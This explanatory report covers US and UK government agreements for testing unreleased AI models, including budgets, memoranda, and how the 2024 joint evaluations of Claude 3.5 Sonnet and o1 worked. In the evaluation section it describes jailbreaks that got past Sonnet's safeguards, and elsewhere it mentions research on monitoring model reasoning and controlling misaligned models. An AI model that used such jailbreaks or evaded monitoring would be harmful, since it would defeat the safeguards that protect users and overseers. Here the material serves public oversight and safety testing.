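
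The agreements are also meant to give the government a clear picture of "the state of international AI competition". This gives officials a reason to test a model even when nobody thinks it is dangerous, because an American model's scores show how far it is ahead of its Chinese rivals. Companies can be fairly comfortable with this purpose, since a large lead over rivals is good publicity, whereas a finding that a model can help to make a weapon may delay its release.

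NIST wrote that the agreements had the "flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". Some flexibility is sensible, since a detailed test plan from 2024 would have been out of date by 2026. But this flexibility may also mean that the two sides renegotiate the details for each model. If so, a company could give less access than before without clearly breaking any term.

### What only the full agreements would show

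Outsiders cannot check any of this against the agreements. The US government does not seem to have released their text under freedom-of-information law. A request might not help much, since agencies can withhold confidential business information and might black out the most important clauses.

The Commerce Department's web page about the new agreements was no longer available on 11 May 2026, six days after the department announced them, Reuters reported (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters' questions. The announcement's text survived in an e-mail bulletin from NIST.

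Testing appears to have continued after the deletion. In the summer of 2026, two people familiar with CAISI's role said it was still testing frontier models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

NIST did not give the legal form of the 2026 agreements. However, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Those two agreements are therefore still memoranda of understanding, while the form of the other three remains unknown.

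At least four important questions remain open:

- How long do testers have a model before its release, and how much notice do they get?
- Can CAISI publish its findings if the company objects?
- Who is liable if a tester leaks a model or its secrets, or if a tested model later causes harm?
- How can either side end the agreement, and what happens to the information already shared?

How much testers can find depends largely on how long they have access to a model. Two days is enough to run a prepared set of questions, while two months gives them time to learn how a particular model fails and develop attacks against it. The executive order of June 2026 invites developers to provide certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, but that offer is separate from the agreements, so their terms can't be inferred from it.

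The December 2024 joint report on OpenAI's o1 shows that the government could publish test results under the first agreements, but not whether OpenAI had to approve the text. If companies can veto reports, the published ones will tend to be those the companies find acceptable, so they would not be a fair sample of what the testers found.

Liability matters more now that testers handle models without safeguards, because a stolen copy would be more dangerous than the public version. It is unclear whether the agreements specify who would be liable for a theft, or whether a company could cite a government test in its defence if it were later sued over the same model.

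At least one of the agreements has survived a dispute between a developer and the government. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to relax its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware reported that two lawsuits were still unresolved in May, when the Commerce Department confirmed its renegotiated agreement with the company. Both sides evidently thought the testing was worth keeping. NIST describes participation as voluntary, so either side could presumably have left, but only the agreement's text would show whether it had to give notice or finish a test already under way.

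### Which developers have signed

NIST has announced testing agreements with five developers.

| Developer | First agreement announced | Known legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Memorandum of understanding, updated by May 2026 |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Memorandum of understanding, updated by May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Not disclosed |
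| xAI | May 2026 | Not disclosed |

Seven weeks after the May announcement, the New York Times reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was the only major American developer that had not agreed to the reviews, and that the administration had been pressing it by e-mail. Tom's Hardware had overlooked Meta when it reported, on the day of the announcement, that every major American frontier developer was taking part. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, summarised the Times report and called the reviews voluntary, "at least in name".

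Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon, according to Hale (2026), in *We hope to sign the agreement soon*. There seem to be no later reports that it has signed, but it could have done so without public notice, because the government does not keep a reliable public list of signatories. Even the May agreements are missing from NIST's list of CAISI news, which runs to December 2026.

Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord in September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord covers companies' internal controls and independent audits, and signing it is not the same as giving CAISI a model to test.

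Whether Meta is the "only" holdout depends on which companies count as major. Amazon, Nvidia, IBM and Cohere joined the 2023 White House commitments, but NIST named none of them in either announcement. Some may have unannounced arrangements.

CAISI also signs agreements with organisations that do not build frontier models. It has a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Under the memorandum, CAISI helps evaluate AI systems that the government is considering buying. This gives it some indirect influence over developers that want federal customers, including any that have not agreed to early testing.

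### Staff and budget

CAISI has a small budget for its long list of tasks. For the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for it out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, according to Federal Budget IQ, which follows congressional spending. That figure is a ceiling, but *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which a group of House members sent to the appropriations committee in April, treats the whole $10 million as allocated.

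| Fiscal year | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | $10 million a year | Annual funding |
| 2025 and 2026 | $10 million in total | Loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Annual funding |
| 2027 | $28 million | President's request to Congress |

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July 2026 that CAISI's annual funding had not grown in three years. IFP and Transformer both put the 2026 total at about $15 million, which includes half of the loan. The government made that loan before the renaming, for the narrower purpose of building evaluation tools, testing models and their safeguards, and developing good practice. Without another loan or a larger appropriation, CAISI's funding would fall by a third when the loan ran out.

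The administration's budget request for 2027 would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to slides that NIST's budget officials presented to its advisory committee on 16 June 2026 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). IFP gives the request as $27 million. The extra money would pay for testing commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysing Chinese models and tracking AI progress.

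The same request that would expand CAISI would cut the overall budget for NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14 per cent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A draft budget in the House of Representatives gave the laboratories slightly less than the president had requested, and the slides do not show how much of that would go to CAISI.

Some members of Congress think even $28 million is too little. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte told a hearing the next month that CAISI probably needed closer to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he had offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources instead attributed the lower figure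 to a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million.

IFP estimated CAISI's costs from the tasks it would carry out. It interviewed people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its estimates with staffing at similar bodies, including UK AISI. It estimated that a limited CAISI that ran basic tests and set basic standards would cost $26 million a year, and one able to carry out every task would cost $84 million. IFP wants CAISI to have more money, and its figures depend heavily on how thoroughly one thinks each task should be done, but even the lower estimate is far more than CAISI had in 2026.

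NIST's announcements do not give the number of CAISI staff. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $15 million would pay for at most 42 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or outside experts. Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI and almost six times the funding.

Hiring is difficult at any budget. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty". CAISI has offices in Washington and in San Francisco, close to many of the developers. It has attracted some well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer gives his title as head of AI safety, so CAISI still uses the word "safety"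 in at least one job title. CAISI's leadership has been less stable, and by November 2026 its officials were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The staff shortage limits what the agreements can achieve. IFP notes that, besides running a standard test, evaluators have to experiment to find the setup that brings out a model's full ability, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem or the test was faulty. Five developers can each send CAISI a new model within a few weeks, while the same staff are also assessing Chinese models and writing standards. A company could therefore give all the access it had promised and still release a model the government had barely examined.

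## How does the UK AI Security Institute arrange its access?

The UK AI Security Institute gets unreleased models through private agreements with individual developers. British ministers have also signed public memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These are mostly about public services and investment, and only Google DeepMind's includes a promise to give the institute access to its models. If a company refuses, the institute has no legal power to compel access. It relies on being useful to developers, and it has far more money and staff for that than its American counterpart.

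### The institute in late 2026

The institute is a research organisation inside the British government. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, reorganised the government and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* specifies that the institute went to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also contains Downing Street and an AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. At the end of November, the institute's website still placed it in the old science and technology department.

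The move brought the testers closer to the prime minister and put them in the same office as the officials trying to spread the use of AI.

The institute's leadership also changed that autumn. Jade Leung gave up her full-time jobs as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

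Most of the figures below come from the AI Security Institute itself and date from mid-2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, repeated the staff figure on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), and HM Treasury announced the extra money on 24 October in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Resource | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
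| Annual budget | £66 million | Mid-2026 |
| Additional investment | £120 million | Announced October 2026 |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Mid-2026 and October 2026 |
| Grants for outside researchers | More than £15 million | Mid-2026 |
| Computing | Priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion | Mid-2026 |

The additional investment equals almost two years of the existing budget, but the Treasury did not say how many years it would cover. The money is for testing new systems, doing research and developing technical standards.

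A British supercomputer does not help the institute test closed models before release, because developers have generally kept those models on their own machines. It is more useful for the institute's own experiments and for models whose weights anyone can download. In 2026, for example, the institute compared the cyber skills of two downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with those of leading closed models.

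Some of the institute's teams study misuse, asking how much a model can help with a cyberattack and how well its safeguards hold. Others study how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, including whether it reliably does what its developer intended and whether it could copy itself or carry out AI research on its own. They also study how people could keep control of a somewhat misaligned model. The institute also studies how AI could influence people's views and how society could cope with its spread. It gives away much of its testing software, including a tool called Inspect, so outside researchers can run similar tests on any model they can access.

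### Expertise without legal power

Members of Parliament and peers have asked several times whether the institute will get legal powers. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied to one such question in July 2025 that expert regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). When a peer asked about binding regulatory functions that October, Baroness Lloyd began her answer with the same principle (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

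Under this approach, a medical regulator would look at a hospital's diagnostic tool and a financial regulator at a bank's lending system. This makes sense for harms that depend on where people use the AI, but it works badly for a general-purpose model that can help an attacker break into a company's network, because no regulator supervises the attacker. The government relies on the institute to address that problem. The institute gets access to models before their public release, but only to those that developers choose to share.

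Ministers became more open to legislation during 2026. In April, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still answered a question about compulsory safety assessments by pointing to regulation at the point of use. In August, the minister told Reuters that the government would consider forcing companies to submit models for testing if that seemed useful, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In his October speech, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

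That speech compared the institute's work with that of the first factory inspectors. Narayan said Parliament's laws to protect children in mills achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four inspectors to enforce them. The minister was arguing that laws need experts to make them work. Unlike the inspectors, the institute's technical specialists, who numbered more than a hundred in 2026, had no law to enforce.

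### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", giving chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples.

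The institute's concerns had included weapons and cyberattacks from the start, and the main addition was criminal misuse. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported that the institute would set up a criminal misuse team, whose tasks included finding ways to stop people using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute also formed a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm.

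The government's announcement of the new priorities ruled out bias and freedom of speech as areas of focus. Leaving bias to existing regulators fits the approach of regulating AI at the point of use, since a biased model does most of its damage when an employer or a bank relies on it. But those regulators do not normally see a model before release, so the change probably left nobody in the British government checking for bias at that stage.

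The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the industry, objected to the defence partnership. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the group took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It argued that such use was itself a security risk because the models have cyber vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable worry about the armed forces' plans for AI, though working with defence scientists can also help testers judge whether a model's knowledge is dangerous.

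The new name changed the research less than these disputes suggest. The institute's founding document covered "both AI safety and security", and in 2026 the institute was still working on alignment, human control and AI's influence on opinion. It published a large study in the journal *Science* on how chatbots persuade people. CAISI's instructions, by contrast, direct its staff towards "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. The two offices dropped "safety" from their names within four months of each other, but the British one kept much more of its safety work.

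### What ministers signed

The government published the Anthropic memorandum on the day it announced the institute's new name. Memoranda with OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December of that year followed. Each is between the company and the old science and technology department, and covers many subjects besides the institute.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
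| Public services | Online government information and services | AI for civil servants and small businesses; possible work on justice, defence and education | AI for government departments; a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum |
| Science and investment | Supply chains, start-ups and scientific research | Data centres and AI Growth Zones | Automated laboratories; early use of scientific AI tools |
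| Work with the institute | Continued research on capabilities and security risks | Possible new programme for sharing technical information | Joint research and exchange of technical information |
| Access to models for the institute | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Priority technical access" |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |

The companies' announcements had the same emphasis. Anthropic presented its memorandum as a way to improve public services with Claude, and OpenAI (2025) presented its memorandum as a partnership for "AI-driven growth". The Anthropic deal soon led to work on an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. According to Anthropic, the department chose the company to help build the assistant, which would begin by helping people find jobs and training.

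The OpenAI text is the vaguest on testing. The company and the government "will collaborate" to understand and reduce security risks, but every specific activity comes after "may include". The Anthropic text is slightly firmer because the two sides "will continue their research collaboration". Anthropic also offered data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude at work. That data could help the government follow AI's effect on jobs, but it reveals little about what an unreleased model can do.

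Google DeepMind promised more than priority access to its models. It also agreed to exchange information with the institute about "indicators of accelerating AI progress", economic effects and new security risks. Such indicators could warn officials that much stronger models were coming before there was anything to test. But the meaning of "priority" is unclear. The memorandum also promises British scientists "priority access" to several of the company's research tools, and it doesn't specify who the institute comes ahead of, so a week's lead over paying customers might satisfy the wording.

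The UK government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are voluntary and not legally binding. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda are also "without prejudice to any binding agreements", meaning they do not affect separate contracts. The Google DeepMind memorandum extends this to "existing or future" agreements.

The wording on government purchasing is more careful. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts each have a sentence intended to keep future procurement decisions open, and the UK government's memorandum with Google DeepMind has several. Under that memorandum, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for contracts, and neither side has to pursue a commercial deal. The extra care is understandable, because a rival that lost a government contract might sue over favouritism, whereas nobody could sue over a model that arrived late for testing.

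In May 2026 Microsoft announced an agreement with the institute. The same month, the Australian Government published its *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Under this memorandum with Britain, the two countries' institutes would share information about AI risks and good testing practice. The overview describes cooperation between governments, so the memorandum would help Australia's new institute learn from the British one but would not oblige any developer to give either institute a model.

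### The institute's own agreements

The terms that matter most to testers are in separate agreements between the institute and each developer. Neither the institute nor the companies appear to have published any of these agreements in full.

Google DeepMind has described one of them. On the day the government published the ministers' memorandum, Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, announced a second memorandum, with the institute, about research. Under it, the company would share "proprietary models, data and ideas", and the two sides would publish joint findings. They planned to work on three subjects:

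- monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble
- finding out how a model can harm people's wellbeing even when it follows their instructions correctly
- simulating real work tasks to predict AI's effect on the labour market.

Isaac and Larter also wrote that the institute had been testing the company's most capable models since November 2023. The testing therefore began two years before either memorandum, under some earlier arrangement. The 2025 memoranda added research and a public promise to the existing relationship.

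The institute's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI also predate the memoranda. Outsiders know about their terms mainly from the companies' accounts of particular tests and from what an official told MPs in 2023. These sources show what access the institute has had on certain occasions, but not what access it is entitled to, how much notice a company must give, or whether a company can offer less next time.

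The same information is missing for the American agreements. Britain is more open because it has published texts signed by ministers and company heads, but those texts contain few of the terms a tester would need. Some secrecy is justified, since a full agreement might reveal how a company protects its weights or what the institute tests for. Publishing a minimum testing period would reveal neither, and would let Parliament see whether companies were keeping to it.

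### Why American companies cooperate with a foreign government

Anthropic and OpenAI have no legal duty to show their models to the UK government, and they already work with US government testers. Yet in June 2026 a government minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August, Narayan called this kind of access "really, really unique", and ITPro reported that only Britain and the United States had it.

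The institute's staff are a large part of the reason companies give it access. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and many of their colleagues also came from AI companies. They know how developers build models and can discuss a fault with the engineers who have to fix it. CAISI also has good specialists, but far fewer, so a company that wants many weeks of expert attention is more likely to get it from the UK institute.

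The institute also started early, testing models for months before the US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements in August 2024. By then it had settled awkward questions about logging and access. Once a company has built secure connections for a group of testers and trusts them with its secrets, working with them on the next model takes much less effort.

Joint research offers developers benefits beyond testing. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all worked with the institute on a paper about reading models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour, a method every developer could use. Rivals may find it easier to work on such a problem with a government body that does not sell AI.

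Cooperation with Britain also fits American policy. The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together, which let the company prepare for two governments at once. The two countries agreed to advance the institutes' partnership in a 2025 technology pact, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*. They planned to develop better ways to measure AI models, better understand the most advanced ones and exchange staff. The pact gave the partnership a basis separate from CAISI's agreements with developers.

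American support could also become a weakness. In the same Lords debate, another speaker said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to block access to Mythos and Fable for anyone who was not a US citizen. The White House might make exceptions for an ally, but the episode suggests that British access depends on the American government as well as on the companies.

AI companies that do business with the British government also have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with its testers. The government buys AI and helps with planning for data centres, and the companies bring it benefits in return. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are to supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which HM Treasury announced together with the institute's extra funding. The memoranda keep procurement formally separate from everything else,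 and there is no public evidence that the government has awarded a contract in exchange for access to a model.

Expertise and goodwill explain why companies usually agree to provide access, but the institute has no equivalent of a contract penalty when one refuses. Anthropic declined to provide Mythos 5.1 before release in September 2026, despite the GOV.UK work and its long record of cooperation with the institute.

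### Informing rather than certifying

The institute has never offered to approve models. In a February 2024 description of its methods, it said that it was not a regulator, that it did not aim to declare any system safe, and that developers remained responsible for their own release decisions. Under its founding document, its job was to inform policy in Britain and abroad. Narayan similarly told Parliament in April 2026 that the institute was to "build an evidence base" about the risks and "inform government decision making". The institute also says that working closely with companies lets it "support their safety-related decisions".

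There are good scientific reasons not to certify models as safe. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but it cannot prove that the model can't, because a more skilful user might succeed where the testers failed. The institute also sees only what companies send it, sometimes for a limited time and sometimes in a version that later changes. A certificate based on that evidence might reassure people more than it should, and a company could use it as a defence if something went wrong.

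On 30 November 2026 the institute published a letter that illustrates how it can inform the government. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), discussed AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that they considered self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but thought that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

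Burnham read the conclusion to a parliamentary committee the same day and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree on an AI compact during Britain's 2027 presidency. Few research bodies can get a warning to a head of government, and from there to the public, so quickly, which is strong evidence that the institute does the job it was given.

Critics say the institute's remit is too narrow. If it finds a serious danger in a model, it can tell the developer and ministers, but only the developer decides whether to release the model. In a Commons debate in December 2025, one MP called for independent oversight and "a strengthened statutory remit for the AI Security Institute", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025). By October 2026, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. The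 institute has to keep the trust of companies that can withhold their models while advising a government that may regulate those companies.

In September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete asking for an urgent meeting and complained that its first request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute has little excuse for keeping Parliament waiting, since its main power is to inform people, though the delay may only have been an administrative lapse while the government was being reorganised that summer.

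The institute's new work on technical standards might eventually narrow the gap between informing and certifying. A standard could set out how to test a model for a particular danger and what result would be acceptable. A regulator or private auditor could then check companies against it, so the institute would not have to approve any model itself. In October Narayan promised the institute a "significant role" in shaping such standards and said the government would publish an initial list of priorities that afternoon.

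For now, a prime minister worried about a model has to rely on persuasion. On 28 November, two days before reading the institute's warning to MPs, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and his office said he would soon speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. In May 2023, Rishi Sunak had asked the same three men for access to their models.

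## What happens during a government evaluation of an unreleased model?

In a typical government evaluation of an unreleased model, the developer and the testers agree what to examine, the developer provides access, and the two sides settle on a version of the model. The testers then run their tests, tell the developer what they found and sometimes publish a report.

In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI ran two joint tests that show the whole process, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and one on OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Far stronger models have since replaced both, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the institutes described their methods in unusual detail.

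### Agreeing on the scope

An evaluation can begin only if the developer offers the model. Anthropic bypassed UK AISI for the first time when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

If the developer is willing, a standing agreement sets the general terms. In March 2026 slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) said that CAISI's memoranda provide privileged access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the company's terms of service. The waiver lets staff jailbreak a model and probe it for security flaws, which a company's terms usually forbid.

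The two sides still have to choose subjects for each model. The institutes tested Sonnet on four: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. They tested o1 on the first three but not on safeguards, and did not explain why. The version of o1 they received lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release, so a test of its safeguards would have had little value.

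US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests and discussed their methods and results with each other. This let them test the same ability in different ways. For cyber abilities, for example, US AISI used publicly available challenges, while UK AISI mostly used privately written ones.

By March 2026, CAISI was testing general capabilities, national security concerns in cyber, chemistry and biology, and how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent. It was also quickly evaluating new Chinese models. NIST listed METR, RAND and SecureBio among the outside organisations that could give CAISI private test questions and data under their agreements, so a small office can cover more subjects than its own staff could write tests for.

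### Getting access to the model

Access ranges from a link to a model on the company's computers to possession of the model itself.

| Level of access | What testers can do | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Interface provided by the company | Send prompts, connect software tools and read replies | Both joint tests of 2024 |
| Interface with safeguards reduced or removed | Measure ability without refusals getting in the way | Frequent in US testing by May 2026; UK AISI has had it too |
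| Inside information, such as design documents and classifier scores | Aim attacks at likely weak points | Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems in 2025 |
| Copy on secure government computers | Ask secret questions without the company seeing them | No public example; the 2026 US agreements allow classified testing |
| Model weights | Run, alter and inspect the model freely | Published Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro |

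US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that they connected to Sonnet through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Their software sent the model a prompt and received its reply, and the testers could adjust how random the replies were.

This access is enough for most tests of ability, but the testers cannot retrain the model or look inside it. The developer keeps the model and can end the access at any time. UK AISI's 2023 agreement on logging settled what the company could see of the testing, but the 2024 reports do not describe how the US testers handled this.

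### Choosing a version

Developers often keep changing a model until its release, so testers may examine a version that differs from the one released. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the early version of o1 they received had trouble using software tools and often formatted its output badly. The testers rewrote their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher.

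The choice of version also depends on what testers want to measure. They can measure ability best on a model without safeguards, but to judge the safeguards they need a version with exactly the safeguards customers will get. A full evaluation may therefore need two or more versions.

The institutes found a partial way round this for Sonnet. When UK AISI used a jailbreak to make the model answer forbidden questions, it also tested whether the jailbreak made the model less able. Sonnet correctly answered 60.1 per cent of a set of difficult but harmless science questions with the jailbreak and 60.6 per cent without it. The jailbreak had removed the refusals while barely reducing the model's ability, so an attacker could expect to use nearly all of that ability.

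### Running the tests

The testers used four techniques on Sonnet, which US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* sets out:

- **Question answering:** the model answers a set of questions, usually with another model marking the answers and a person checking them.
- **Agent tasks:** the model gets a goal and some software tools and works until it succeeds or runs out of steps.
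- **Qualitative probing:** an expert watches the model work and looks for strengths and weaknesses that a score would miss.
- **Red-teaming:** specialists try to make the model answer malicious requests.

An agent task runs as a loop. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything the model has done so far. The model replies with its next action, such as a command to search a folder. The software runs the command inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model.

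Most of the cyber tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text, the flag. A program can mark these tasks by checking the string the model submits. UK AISI gave the model very little help, sometimes only the address where it had hidden the flag. It graded the tasks by the skill they required, from that of a technically minded beginner to that of a well-resourced nation state. Most tasks tested the two lowest levels and none reached the nation-state level, so high scores would have shown only that the institute needed harder tasks.

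Before the main run, staff tested their software on a separate set of practice tasks, read the results by hand and fixed whatever was holding the model back. This matters because a fault in the test looks like a weakness in the model. Even so, UK AISI discovered during the Sonnet test that one of its tools was timing out and that its prompts omitted the target computer's name. Fixing both raised the scores. For o1, staff ran the full set of tests, found that problems remained, went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again.

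UK AISI also gave Sonnet hints on some of the tasks it had failed. In "My Place", the model regularly found two of the three security flaws, but even with extra help it could not exploit the one involving cryptography. In "Cookie Injection", it failed even when the testers gave it the correct method and part of the code. These results are more informative than a score of zero because they suggest that a human partner would have needed real skill to finish the attack.

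### What the two tests found

The institutes compared Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, although not every test included all three. When they tested o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models. The comparisons were meant to show whether a new model added to the danger from models already on sale.

| Test | Number of tasks | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
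|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber challenges | 40 | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber tasks, apprentice level | 14 for Sonnet, 13 for o1 | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US AI development | 9 | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering | 6 groups of tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 6 groups of tasks for Sonnet | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The AI development scores measure how far a model improved another AI system, where 100 per cent is the best human result. The other scores are success rates. The institutes changed some conditions between the tests, so the Sonnet and o1 columns are not directly comparable. In AI development, for instance, Sonnet had five attempts at each task and o1 had ten.

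For biology, US AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical laboratory knowledge. Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on DNA and protein sequences when it could write and run code, and about as well at reading tables. It did clearly worse than the experts on the other three subjects. Its scores on sequences were much lower without the code tools, so testing a model without such tools can easily underestimate its abilities.

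When testing o1, US AISI also turned 200 of the sequence questions into open-ended ones. Scores generally fell, so the models had probably been getting some answers right by ruling out the wrong options. But some answers that US AISI marked wrong were very close. In one case, o1 gave the length of a piece of DNA as 380 units when the answer was 379.

Sonnet's safeguards performed badly. US AISI used variants of publicly known jailbreaks to get answers to most harmful requests in every category it tested. UK AISI reused an attack it had built for the previous Sonnet without changing it. On a public set of harmful requests, the attack worked 78 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and at least once in five attempts for 98 per cent of the requests. Other models were also vulnerable to jailbreaks, and Sonnet resisted one of UK AISI's other attacks better than its predecessor had.

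NIST concluded that o1 mostly performed about as well as the comparison models but was somewhat more capable in cryptography. The institutes warned strongly that nobody should treat either set of results as a sign that a model was safe or suitable for release. They had tested a narrow range of subjects for a limited time and had spent far less on running the models than a person would have cost. Real users would probably find better ways to use the models.

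### How much one score can establish

In the best-known result from the o1 test, the model solved 18 of US AISI's 40 cyber challenges (45 per cent) at least once in ten attempts. The two best comparison models each solved 14 (35 per cent).

The 40 challenges are a sample of all the similar challenges that US AISI might have used, and another sample would have given a different score. The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary. It depends on the score, *p*, and the number of tasks, *N*:

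standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*N* − 1)) = √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.08

The standard error is therefore about 8 percentage points, the same figure that US AISI and UK AISI published. The 95 per cent margin of error is twice that, about 16 points either way. Based on this test, o1's success rate on similar challenges could plausibly have been from 29 to 61 per cent. The range for the best comparison models would be about 20 to 50 per cent, so the two ranges overlap heavily.

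Overlapping ranges make the evidence for o1 look weaker than it was, because the models all attempted the same challenges. Against each of the two best comparison models, o1 solved every challenge the other model solved and four more. If two models were equally good, and either was equally likely to be the one that solved each of those four challenges, the same model would solve all four one time in eight. The result is therefore reason to suspect, but not proof, that o1 was better.

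The test showed that o1 could solve those 18 challenges. Luck cannot explain all of its extra successes, since it solved one cryptography challenge in all ten attempts and no comparison model solved it once. o1 solved only challenges that the fastest human teams had finished within 75 minutes in the original competitions. But US AISI could not rule out that o1 would have solved more with better tools or more attempts, and the margin of error does not cover that possibility. The score also could not show whether o1 would help a criminal break into a real company, where there is no hidden flag and someone may be monitoring the network.

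US AISI would have needed about 160 challenges to halve the margin of error. UK AISI had even fewer tasks at each level. It reported that the upgraded Sonnet solved 36 per cent of 14 apprentice-level tasks in November, or five tasks, and 46 per cent of 13 in December, or six. A small change in the test therefore moved the same model's score by ten points.

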